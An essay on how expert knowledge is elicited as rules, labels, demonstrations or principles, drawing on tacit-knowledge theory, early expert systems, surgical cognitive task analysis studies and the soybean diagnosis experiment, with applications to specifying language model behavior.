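# Eliciting expert knowledge as rules or as examples to specify model behavior

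## Tacit judgment and four ways of expressing it

Elicitation is any procedure for getting knowledge out of a person in a form that others can use. Hospitals do it when senior surgeons teach junior ones. Programmers have done it since the 1960s to build software that makes the decisions a specialist would make. Companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it, for example, when they ask physicians what makes a good answer to a health question.

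Experts can express what they know in four main forms. A *heuristic* (or rule) is an if-then condition that settles some cases but may be wrong about others or not cover them. A *label* is the expert's verdict on one case, without reasons. A *demonstration* is the expert's own performance of the task. A *principle* is a general statement of what matters and why, which someone has to interpret before it settles a case. The choice between these forms matters mainly because experts can't explain every decision they make. The skill they use to decide cases but can't fully put into words is called *tacit judgment*.

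### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) call this Polanyi's Paradox in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. Polanyi had argued for it in an earlier essay, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote that a cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot tell how, and may hold an "entirely wrong" idea of it while cycling happily. For elicitation, a mistaken theory is worse than none, because an expert who has one will confidently dictate rules they don't follow, whereas an expert who admits to not knowing how they do it has at least warned the interviewer.

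Polanyi's explanation is that we recognize a face by relying on many small features while attending to the whole, and if we attend to the features, we no longer see the whole. In the same way, a batter who looks at the bat misses the ball. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked like this too. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside with a teacher. He allowed that later study can sometimes uncover the details we rely on, so tacit knowledge need not stay tacit.

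Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", he writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realize what the listener needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which Monoskop's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* repeats in a summary of Collins's 2010 book. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but only the society that eats the bread can settle how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but not the collective kind, "as far as we can foresee". The three usually occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks them, so when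 an expert doesn't answer, an interviewer can't tell at once whether a better question would help.

Collins has since applied the idea to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026). It describes gravitational-wave physicists who received a professional-looking paper from the fringe of their field and decided not to follow it up. Their reasons included tacit aspects of style and never having heard of the journal. As a science matures, people write down some of this tacit knowledge, "but never all of it", and language models learn from what people have written. This argument concerns what models learn without deliberate elicitation. Elicitation is an attempt to write down more, so I read the argument as a reason to do it and a warning that some of the knowledge will remain unwritten.

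### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's if-then rules to a case, ran into this problem in the 1970s and were still working on it in the 1980s. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) argued that such programs owed their performance mainly to the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily to clever methods of inference. The hard part would then be getting that knowledge into the program, which he called "the bottleneck problem". He argued, much as Polanyi had, that experts keep much of their knowledge private because they are unable to share it, not because they are unwilling.

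The essay opens with an example of getting past the bottleneck, a program called PUFF that interpreted breathing tests. Engineers worked with one lung physiologist through 100 cases, chosen to span the range of diseases, and extracted 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. They then tested PUFF on 150 other cases. Its diagnoses agreed with the physiologist's roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the engineers defined a match. The project took under 50 hours of the physiologist's time.

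The physiologist developed the 55 rules by working through cases, and further cases exposed their faults. The expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when the rules so far led logically to a wrong diagnosis. A related Stanford program, TEIRESIAS, turned this into a procedure. When a physician rejected a diagnosis, the program led them back through the chain of rules to the one that needed fixing. So even when rule-based systems were at their most popular, researchers elicited much of the experts' knowledge through examples.

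### One judgment in four forms

Suppose a nurse at an orthopedic clinic reads patients' messages and decides which need an urgent reply. Six days after a knee replacement, a patient writes that the calf of that leg feels tight and sore, blames the exercises, and asks whether to carry on with the stairs. The nurse treats the message as urgent because a sore calf soon after surgery can mean a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs. Here is the same judgment in each form.

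| Form | What the nurse produces |
|---|---|
| Heuristic | If the patient had leg surgery in the last six weeks and reports pain or swelling in one calf, mark the message urgent. |
| Label | Urgent. |
| Demonstration | "Please stop the exercises for now. A sore calf this soon after surgery can be a clot, so we need to see you today. I'll phone you in the next few minutes. If you feel short of breath or have chest pain, call an ambulance." |
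| Principle | Answer first where waiting could turn a treatable problem into lasting harm, even if the patient sounds unworried, because patients often can't tell which symptoms are dangerous. |

The heuristic gives a condition and a verdict, and anyone can check whether they fit a case. The receiver still has to decide whether "tight" counts as pain, and what to do about a patient whose scan came back clear this morning. The heuristic does not cover a patient with a sore calf after a twelve-hour flight. Heuristics used in practice can be very specific. In *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Hoffman (2005) describes a weather forecaster who counted how many floors of the downtown buildings were visible through the fog. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman adds that no formal procedure document would have allowed such a rule.

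Writing a rule takes a minute, but revising it takes much longer. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote a guideline for sorting patients' messages into four levels, from self-care to emergency. Two researchers labeled 50 messages independently, compared their disagreements, and revised the guideline through six rounds, adding edge cases and an order of priority for conflicting rules. Drawing out the reasoning behind a rule takes even longer. In *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, Militello (2026) reports that interviews using one established method take up to two hours for a single incident.

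Labels spare the nurse all of this, because labeling uses the skill directly and doesn't require explaining it. But labels leave out the reason. From "urgent" alone, a receiver can't tell whether the surgery, the calf or the sixth day was decisive, and needs many more labeled messages to find out, ideally including some that differ in only one respect. Each label takes seconds, but the total time grows with the number of messages, and it grows faster when every pair has to be compared. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) had clinicians judge which message was more urgent in every possible pair within each of two 30-message inboxes, which required 435 judgments per inbox.

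Labels also reflect local standards. Gatto and colleagues note that clinicians' notions of "urgent" vary with specialty, experience and location, and they know of no accepted standard outside emergency medicine. In Collins's terms, part of the nurse's judgment is collective. A receiver who learns from one clinic's labels also learns that clinic's norms, and nothing in the labels marks those norms as local.

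The demonstration holds the most information. It contains the verdict, the tone, the order in which to say things and the warning about breathlessness, which the nurse might never have thought to put in a rule. Polanyi held that an apprentice who watches a master picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself" (quoted in Gulick, *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, under "Apprenticeship"). But the receiver has difficulty separating substance from habit, such as whether the phone call is essential or this nurse just likes phoning. Each demonstration takes minutes, but it has more than one use. Gatto and colleagues used a language model to recover labels from replies that clinicians had already written. If the reply sent the patient to the emergency department, the model placed the original message in the most urgent of six levels. The label alone would not be enough to reconstruct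 the reply.

The principle covers headaches, wounds and chest pains, which the calf rule does not, and it includes a reason. But it doesn't mention calves, so a receiver who knows nothing about clots will read it, agree with it, and leave the patient waiting. Polanyi wrote in 1958, in lines that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020) reproduces, that the rules of an art are maxims, useful only to someone who can integrate them into practical knowledge. A principle is easy to write but hard to check, because the nurse has to watch people apply it to find out whether they took it as intended. I suspect principles were of little use to a program like PUFF because it had only its 55 rules, and are of more use to a language model because it has been trained on a great deal of medical writing.

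### Two ways to lose a judgment

Knowledge can be lost when the expert doesn't express it or when the receiver misreads what the expert did express. The nurse may leave out that some contraceptive pills raise the risk of clots, because every colleague knows it. The receiver may take "recent surgery" to mean surgery this week when the nurse meant within the last six weeks. Polanyi thought some risk of misreading was unavoidable, since even a definition that works by pointing at examples leaves "a gap to be bridged by an intelligent effort" on the learner's part.

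Both losses show up as the receiver deciding differently from the nurse, but they need different remedies. Better questions help recover what the nurse left out, while a misreading calls for clearer wording, worked examples or a more capable reader. One way to tell the two apart is to have the nurse apply the written rule literally to new messages, using no other knowledge. If the result differs from the nurse's own judgment, the rule is missing something. If the result matches the nurse's judgment but the receiver's decision doesn't, the receiver misread the rule. This test works much less well for labels and demonstrations, which have no wording to apply literally.

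Real data are rarely so clear. After Zhou and Li had finished their guideline, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it to label 300 messages. Two researchers then reviewed the messages using the same guideline and changed 114 of the labels. The model may have misread the guideline, but the researchers had argued over it through six rounds of revisions and could also have relied on knowledge they never wrote into it.

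### How a language model takes in each form

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the *prompt*, the text it is given. The simplest way to convey a heuristic or a principle is to write it into the prompt as an instruction. Labels and demonstrations can also go in the prompt as *in-context examples*, which are a few solved cases placed before the new one. Adding instructions or examples to the prompt does not change the weights.

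*Fine-tuning* continues the model's training on the expert's labels or replies, adjusting the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce them. To train on *reward*, developers first train a model to score responses, often from *preference pairs* (two responses to the same request, with the better one marked), and then adjust the language model toward responses that score well. The usual formula, named after Bradley and Terry, converts the scores r of two items into the probability that an expert would prefer A to B: 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training can also introduce principles, through documents that developers call constitutions.

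Two of the triage studies offer a preliminary comparison of these routes. Gatto and colleagues trained models of the same modest size on urgency comparisons, some by ordinary fine-tuning and some with the Bradley–Terry formula. The two methods improved inbox sorting by 15 and 16 points over untrained models of that size, so the route made little difference there. Zhou and Li found that a small model with written instructions and 12 in-context examples did somewhat better than an older, much smaller one fine-tuned on 700 labels, though the margins of error overlapped. I wouldn't rely on that comparison, because another language model wrote the 700 labels and nobody corrected them.

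### Measuring what got through

The basic test is *held-out agreement*, the share of unseen cases that a model or person given the elicited knowledge decides as the expert does. Suppose the nurse judges 100 new messages and finds 10 urgent. The system flags 12, including 8 of the nurse's 10. It raises 4 false alarms and misses 2 urgent messages, so it agrees with the nurse on 94 of the 100.

That sounds excellent until one notices that a system which never flagged anything would score 90. Three other measures look only at the urgent cases:

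- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- *Recall* is the share of right cases that the system flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. It stays low if either one is low.

Only 26 of the 300 test messages in Zhou and Li's triage study were emergencies, so a system that never flagged anything would miss every emergency, a recall of zero, and still be right about 91% of the messages. Zhou and Li therefore report recall on emergencies separately.

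None of these measures protects against a badly chosen set of cases. If every message the nurse labeled came from surgical patients at an orthopedic clinic, a system that had learned "sore calf after an operation" might match the nurse almost perfectly on new messages from that clinic. But in a maternity ward, nothing it had learned would help it judge a message from a woman who has a violent headache and sees flashing lights a week after giving birth. Her message is *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the cases used in training, and the system's high score at the orthopedic clinic would not have revealed the problem.

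Zhou and Li's results show how much the choice of cases can inflate a system's measured performance. They measured agreement between Claude's labels and the final human ones with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement due to chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.86 on 40 messages picked because Claude was confident and the case was clear, but 0.35 on the 300 test messages. Both sets came from the same website, so this compares easy cases with ordinary ones and is not a true out-of-distribution test. The best early example of something closer to such a test is DENDRAL, an expert system that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum reported that it rivaled human experts, and was often more accurate, but only within the few families of molecules for which specialists had given it their knowledge.

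## Surgeons describing a procedure they know well

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation that doctors perform when a patient can't breathe and they can't open the airway any other way. The surgeon cuts through the membrane just below the Adam's apple and slides a tube into the windpipe. The operation is short and its steps come in a fixed order, so researchers can list them and count how many an expert mentions.

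In 2010, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching a procedure. They then interviewed the three using *cognitive task analysis* (CTA), a method of structured interviewing and observation designed to bring out decisions that experts leave unsaid. They also recruited three more surgeons for CTA interviews and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports that the first three surgeons covered an average of 20 steps (44%) when they described the procedure unprompted at the start of the interview. With the CTA questions, the average rose to 31 steps (66%), which still left 15 unmentioned.

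The list contained 27 action steps, 14 items of clinical knowledge and 5 decisions. While teaching, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They left out decisions more often than actions, but the sample is small. The three surgeons had 15 chances in total to mention a decision and missed about 11, so one more mention would have changed the figure by 7 points. The surgeons also explained *how* to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. If only explained actions are counted, they left out actions more often than decisions.

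These percentages cover only what the surgeons said. A resident in the room also watches the surgeon's hands and can learn some of what the surgeon leaves unsaid about an action. Decisions are much harder to see. If the surgeon considers a longer incision and rejects it, there is nothing to watch. The missing decisions are therefore probably the more serious loss, whatever the exact percentages.

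An earlier study at the same university found much the same with colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons whom their department regarded as outstanding teachers. The surgeons thought aloud as they worked, were told to be as thorough as possible, and could afterwards add anything they had missed. They mentioned 46% to 61% of 26 essential steps, explained how to do 26% to 50% of them, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions.

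### Where the 70% figure comes from

Experts "omit about 70% of the decisions they make" when they describe a complex task, according to *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a training workshop notice by Yates, Feldon and Clark (2011). Versions of this figure appear throughout the literature on medical training, but they measure different things. Clark (2010) writes in *Recent Neuroscience and Cognitive Research Findings on Cyber Learning* that top experts provide only 30% of the information about how they perform a task. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* applies the 70% to "analytical and critical decisions". Clinical teachers recall about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies, according to *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*. This is a weaker claim, because an expert could forget most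 of their automated decisions and still report every deliberate one.

The workshop notice and Clark's slides give no source for the figure. *An Analysis of the Failure of Electronic Media and Discovery-Based Learning* (2010), a handbook chapter whose first author is also Clark, credits it to Feldon and Clark's *Instructional implications of cognitive task analysis* (2006), an eight-page book chapter. That chapter predates the colonoscopy study by two years, so the figure can't have come from the surgical counts, which are better read as later tests of it.

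In another such test, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt (a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury) into the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, five described it using instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, had a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview.

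| Study | Procedure | Surgeons describing it without CTA | Surgeons giving CTA interviews | Decisions left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | Colonoscopy | 3 | The same 3 | 57% to 75%, average 65% |
| Clark and colleagues | Artery shunt | 9 | 1 other | Nearly 70% |
| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | Cricothyrotomy | 3 | The same 3, and 3 more | 73% |

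The three results agree well, but they come from 15 surgeons, three procedures and overlapping teams. Clark and Sullivan both worked on the colonoscopy and shunt papers. The colonoscopy paper also gives the number of decision points as 14 in one place and 16 in another, and only one analyst did the interviewing and scoring. About 70% is a fair estimate of how many listed decisions a surgeon leaves out when describing an operation unaided. There is very little evidence that the figure holds for expertise in general, which is how people usually quote it.

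### Automation and other reasons for leaving things out

The usual explanation is that practiced skill becomes automatic. A beginner has to think about each step, and people can handle only three or four new things at once. With practice, the steps blend into routines that run fast and need no attention. Psychologists call this a change from declarative knowledge (knowing facts) to procedural knowledge (knowing how to perform). On this account, experts omit steps because they no longer notice doing them. Sullivan and colleagues write that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do.

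That seems too strong. The cricothyrotomy surgeons each produced 11 more steps once somebody asked the right questions, so they still had access to those steps but lacked a cue. Other omissions may have nothing to do with automation. The colonoscopy list includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which a surgeon might think too obvious to mention to a doctor. Collins would call this relational knowledge, which is tacit only because the speaker misjudges what the listener needs. The instruction to be thorough was meant to prevent this, but an expert still has to judge what thorough means for someone who knows far less.

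*The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes cricothyrotomy as relatively straightforward and notes that even expert surgeons don't perform it very often. If practice causes omissions, surgeons should describe this operation more completely than colorectal surgeons describe colonoscopy, which is routine work for them. Yet the surgeons describing cricothyrotomy left out at least as many decisions. The automation account could reasonably explain this, because surgeons cut tissue and place tubes constantly, even if they rarely do this particular operation. To test that explanation, researchers would need to measure how automatic each step is. They could, for example, give surgeons a second task to do at the same time, then check whether the steps they still perform well are the ones they fail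 to mention.

### Explaining afterwards and thinking aloud

Like Polanyi's cyclist, experts can also be wrong about how they do something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often give wrong reasons for their choices. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none gave position as a reason, and nearly all said no when the experimenters asked whether it could have played a part.

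Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people know the results of their thinking but have little or no direct access to the process. When asked why they did something, people offer a plausible theory of why anyone would do it. One piece of evidence was that outsiders who had only a description of an experiment guessed the same causes that participants reported. If participants had been observing their own minds, they should have done better than the outsiders. Similarly, a surgeon who explains a choice of incision may be repeating what the textbook says. Experts can also misreport how much weight they give to different pieces of evidence.

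Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the problem was what researchers asked and when. While people work on a problem, they can put into words the information passing through their short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon argued that thinking aloud like this may slow people down but doesn't change the course of their thinking. People who are asked for an explanation, however, have to infer one, and if they are asked afterwards, they may also have forgotten what they were thinking. The shoppers had presumably never attended to position, so they had nothing to report and made something up. The practical advice is to have experts say whatever comes to mind as they work, without asking them to justify it.

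The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since neither expects people to report something they never attended to. On Ericsson and Simon's account, someone thinking aloud leaves a gap at a fully automatic step rather than stating a false rule, which is useful because an interviewer can look for gaps. The colonoscopy surgeons did leave such gaps while thinking aloud. But the study is not a clean test of Ericsson and Simon's method, because the surgeons were also teaching a resident and so explaining themselves, which Ericsson and Simon advise against.

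### A CTA interview from start to finish

CTA covers many techniques. The handbook chapter that credits the 70% figure to Feldon and Clark also sets out a typical interview. The analyst reads up on the field first, so as not to waste the expert's time. Hoffman gives the example of a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, in which it would have made no sense to ask "What is limestone?" The rest goes roughly like this:

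1. The expert lists the main subtasks in the order in which they do them.
2. The expert describes at least five real problems that anyone who had mastered the task could solve, ranging from routine to highly complex.
3. For each subtask, the analyst asks what the expert does, in sequence. The analyst also asks which decisions come up, when, what the alternatives are and what settles the choice between them.
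4. The analyst asks which concepts the expert relies on, what event starts the procedure, what equipment it takes and how fast or accurate the work must be. Another question is whether the expert has to smell, taste or touch anything.
5. The analyst transcribes the recording and turns it into a written protocol in a standard format, which the expert corrects.
6. After interviewing other experts in the same way, the analyst has them correct each other's protocols, merges the results into one document and sends it to everyone for approval.

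Campbell and colleagues followed much the same procedure with six trauma surgeons to produce a cricothyrotomy course. Their checklist shows why the question about the senses matters, since one step is to confirm *by touch* where the membrane is. The questions about alternatives and criteria lead the expert to answer in if-then statements. Most of the knowledge comes out of the interview as heuristics, whatever form it had in the surgeon's head. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing each hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work.

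General questions also tend to get general answers about what the expert normally does. In the *critical decision method*, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, the interviewer instead asks about a real past incident, preferably one that tested the expert's skill. In Hoffman's template for a short version, the interviewer says "walk me through your most recent problem", writes the events down as a timeline, and goes over it again for corrections and additions. For each entry, the interviewer then asks what information the expert needed to make the judgment, where they got it, and how the case compared with typical ones. The full method adds what-if questions, such as what the expert would have done if a key fact had been different.

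According to the handbook chapter, CTA interviews with experienced neonatal nurses revealed a strategy for spotting life-threatening infections in premature babies that worked significantly better than the textbook method. Militello used the critical decision method to develop training for pediatricians in recognizing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and reports that the training improved recognition and patient outcomes. The method is now common in medicine. Swaby, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 80 studies that used CTA to understand clinicians' decisions, 37 of which used the critical decision method. Most of the 80 dealt with routine events, though, and only three with rare ones, where written guidance is likely to be weakest.

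Ericsson and Simon's objection is fairly strong here because the incident may be months old and the expert may fill gaps with guesses. Asking what information the expert had, and when, is safer than asking why they acted, and hospital records can sometimes confirm the answer. Other questions can lead experts to invent answers. For example, Hoffman's template includes "Did you make a spatial picture in your head?", and an expert may well say yes just to be helpful.

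### What the training achieves

If the interviews recover knowledge that ordinary teaching omits, people who learn from the results should perform better, and on average they do. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's (2013) meta-analysis of CTA-based training found an effect of 0.871 in Hedges's *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average CTA-trained learner does better than about 81% of the comparison group.

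An older and larger estimate comes from a doctoral dissertation by Lee (2004). The handbook chapter reports it as an effect of 1.72 and a performance gain of 53% across 39 comparisons. Clark's slides from the same year cite the same dissertation for a gain of 47% across 34 studies. The chapter also says that Lee's comparisons drew on tests before and after training, and gains measured that way often look larger than differences between groups. The 2013 figure is safer to use.

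Campbell and colleagues' trial is an example of what goes into such averages. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to either a cricothyrotomy course based on the CTA interviews or the usual course. Surgeons who didn't know which course each trainee had taken then scored the trainees as they operated on a model. The CTA group averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the other group 15.14, a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ significantly on a written knowledge test. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the CTA course, so the CTA group had in effect been taught what the checklist scored. The CTA group's instructor was also one of the six surgeons interviewed, while the other group's instructor had never seen the material.

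Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, describe a wider problem with earlier studies, which changed the teaching method along with the source of the content. In a spreadsheet course that the handbook chapter counts as evidence for CTA, one group received direct instruction based on an expert's strategies and scored 89%, while the other had to discover how to do the task and scored 34%. Much of that gap could come from receiving direct instruction, whatever its source.

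A trial by Velmahos and colleagues (2004), including Clark, is more convincing. Half of a hospital's new surgical residents used CTA-based instruction to learn how to place a catheter in a large vein, and half learned the traditional way, by watching and listening to experts. The experts who taught the traditional group had also given the CTA interviews, so both groups drew on the same people's knowledge. Over the following year, senior surgeons who didn't know which training each resident had received watched the residents treat real patients. According to the handbook chapter, the CTA group made decisions that were 60% to 70% better and made no serious errors, while the others made several damaging ones. The teaching still differed in more than its content, but harm to patients is a better test than a score on the interviewers' own checklist.

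### Knowledge that never reaches the list

All the omission figures depend on a complete list of steps, but the researchers built their lists from what experts told them. Knowledge that no expert could state, even when prompted, is missing from the list and so isn't counted as an omission. The prompted surgeons described 31 of 46 steps. If surgeons also relied on 20 steps that nobody could put into words, the true share would be 47% instead of 66%, and more interviews wouldn't reveal the difference.

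The list can also include steps that don't belong on it. If one surgeon's personal habit is listed and colleagues don't object, every surgeon who leaves it out appears to be omitting something. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they found no established standard for colonoscopy and might have got different results with different experts. The problem is more serious in the shunt study to the extent that the protocol from its single CTA interview served as the standard, because the method was then being judged against a list it had produced.

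There is also no single obvious list of steps for a given operation. The cricothyrotomy list in the omission study has 46 steps, while Campbell and colleagues' checklist has 17. *Development of a Reliable, Valid Procedural Checklist* lists 27 items for the same procedure, based on the literature and three rounds of revision by experts in emergency medicine and trauma surgery. Some of the difference reflects purpose, since a list for scoring trainees can leave out background knowledge. But the percentage of steps omitted depends heavily on how finely the list divides the procedure.

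A surgeon whose description gets a perfect score might still not convey the most important part. One decision point on the colonoscopy list is to "determine how much you can push without causing harm". A surgeon gets full credit for mentioning it, and the resident learns that there is a limit, which is worth knowing, but not what it feels like in the hand.

So the surgical studies mostly measure knowledge that experts could have stated but didn't. Good questions recover a fair amount of it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules. Finding the rest takes evidence other than what experts say. Researchers can have novices follow the finished list exactly and look for cases where the novices fail and surgeons succeed. Where experts leave a record of their decisions, as math tutors do in their replies to students, researchers can also try to infer the missing rules from that record.

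## Soybean diagnosis and clinical judgment: stated rules against rules inferred from cases

Language models can now infer rules from experts' past decisions. Two much older experiments did this with simpler tools and are easier to check. The soybean disease experiment compared the inferred rules with rules a plant pathologist had stated, and the psychiatric diagnosis experiment compared the inferred rule with the clinician whose decisions it was based on.

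### One expert system with two sets of rules

In the 1970s, computer scientists and plant pathologists at the University of Illinois began work on an expert system to diagnose soybean diseases for farmers. Michalski and Chilausky considered the usual interviews with an expert slow and laborious, and compared them with a second method, in which a computer inferred rules from examples. They published the comparison in 1980 as *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* and again in 1999 as *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*.

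The expert was Barry Jacobsen, a soybean specialist. According to Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), he was already well known for a classification of these diseases. Jacobsen explained how to recognize each disease, and the engineers turned his explanations into formal rules. A program inferred the other set of rules from diagnosed plants alone, each recorded as the name of its disease and a list of its features.

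Both sets of rules had to use the same features. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983) describes a later version called PLANT/ds, which used 41 features, including the month, the rainfall and whether leaf spots have yellow halos. Michalski, Davis and colleagues chose features that mattered for diagnosis and that a farmer could report without a microscope. They also chose the possible values of each feature, separating two values only where the difference might change a diagnosis.

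The pathologists regarded some symptoms as more important than others, which a plain if-then rule can't express. So the team divided each stated rule into significant conditions, which earned 80% of the score, and confirmatory ones, which earned 20%. The rule for powdery mildew was:

- *Significant:* it is August or September, the leaves are abnormal, and mildew is growing on the upper surface of the leaves.
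- *Confirmatory:* rainfall is below normal, and the temperature is normal or above.

Each part's score is the average of its conditions' scores. In an example from Michalski and colleagues, a farmer reports mildew on the upper leaf surface in August, after normal rain and normal temperatures. All three significant conditions for powdery mildew hold, and so does one of the two confirmatory ones, so it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79. The system names the disease with the highest score and lists any other within 0.2 of it as an alternative, so the farmer sees both. If the mildew were on the *lower* surface, powdery mildew would score 0.63. The system would drop it because the team had set a threshold of 0.65 for stated rules, and downy mildew would come first with 0.9.

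The program that induced rules from cases worked quite differently. It took one diagnosed plant and looked for a broad combination of conditions that fitted this plant but no plant with a different disease. It then set aside every plant that the combination explained and started again with one of those left over. The finished rule is a list of such combinations joined by "or". The induced rule for purple seed stain has two:

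- The leaves are normal, and the seeds are abnormal but of normal size.
- The plants came up and grew to a normal height, rainfall was normal or above, the damage is minor, any leaf spots have no yellow halos, and the seeds are abnormal and discolored but of normal size.

A pathologist would probably not have written the first of these rules, because it leaves out the purple stain that gives the disease its name. The rule works as long as no other disease in the collection damages the seeds this way while sparing the leaves. The program learned to tell a fixed set of diseases apart, which takes less knowledge than describing each one. If a new seed disease reached Illinois, this rule might well misdiagnose it as purple seed stain, whereas a rule that required purple seeds might not.

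### The results and whether the contest was fair

The 1980 comparison covered 15 diseases. The program learned from 290 plants, and the team tested both sets of rules on 340 others. These are the results that Michalski and colleagues give for 340 cases in their 1983 report:

| | Stated rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease ranked first or listed as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
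| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |

People usually cite the 26-point gap in the first row. The stated rules do much better in the second row. In about a quarter of the cases, they listed the right disease but did not rank it first. Jacobsen had evidently conveyed what each disease looks like, but the rules lacked a good way to choose between diseases that look alike.

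Part of that weakness may be due to the engineers. Jacobsen could say which symptoms were significant and which only confirmatory, but the team assumed the 80/20 split between them, applied it to every disease, and weighted all conditions within each part equally. *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases* (Mahoney and Mooney, 1993) reports that the split in the 1980 paper was 90/10. The program that induced the other rules could learn from 290 cases how to separate similar diseases, whereas the stated rules relied on the team's assumed weights.

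The team tried several ways of combining the conditions and gave each set of rules the method and threshold that suited it best, so the scoring was fair in that respect. If they chose the methods and thresholds on the same 340 cases used for scoring, both scores are a little too high.

The choice of features is a more serious problem, and it favored the program. Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, object that the program started with knowledge that experts had supplied, so the experiment compared a mixture of the two methods with pure interviewing. Somebody who understood soybeans had already decided that halos around leaf spots were worth recording and that the exact shade of the leaves was not. Michie, who favored induction and whose laboratory built software for it, agreed that the list of features has to come from a specialist. He added that specialists find it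 easy to provide this list even when they can't state whole rules, although they tend to include unnecessary features. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having an expert name the features and a program work out how to combine them, but no evidence that a program can do without the expert.

Jacobsen also had only one attempt in the figures above, whereas the lung physiologist behind PUFF had corrected rules case by case. Michie reports that Jacobsen's first rules scored 83%, and that Jacobsen then raised this to 93% by working hard at the computer. The induced rules scored over 99%, with one plant wrong out of 376, and Jacobsen adopted them as reference material in place of the stated ones. This account is secondhand, and its figures don't match the 1983 report. The case counts, at least, differ because the 1980 paper left out four of the 19 diseases in the full data files, which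 hold 307 plants for training and 376 for testing (Bloedorn and Edwards, 1992, *Soybean data explanation*).

Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to reproduce the stated rules' scores around 1990 and couldn't, even for simple rules. The published rule for one root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten test plants with that disease came from places with above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the stated rule required normal rainfall or more, while the induced rule required normal rainfall or less. The public data file also described 144 plants as having normal stems that had fallen over, apparently because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Edwards suspected that the public file differed from the one the team had used, so the failure doesn't show that the original scores were wrong. But it does make the exact size of the gap between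 stated and induced rules unreliable. The gap was somewhere between 16 and 26 points for the first-draft rules, and perhaps 6 after Jacobsen's revision.

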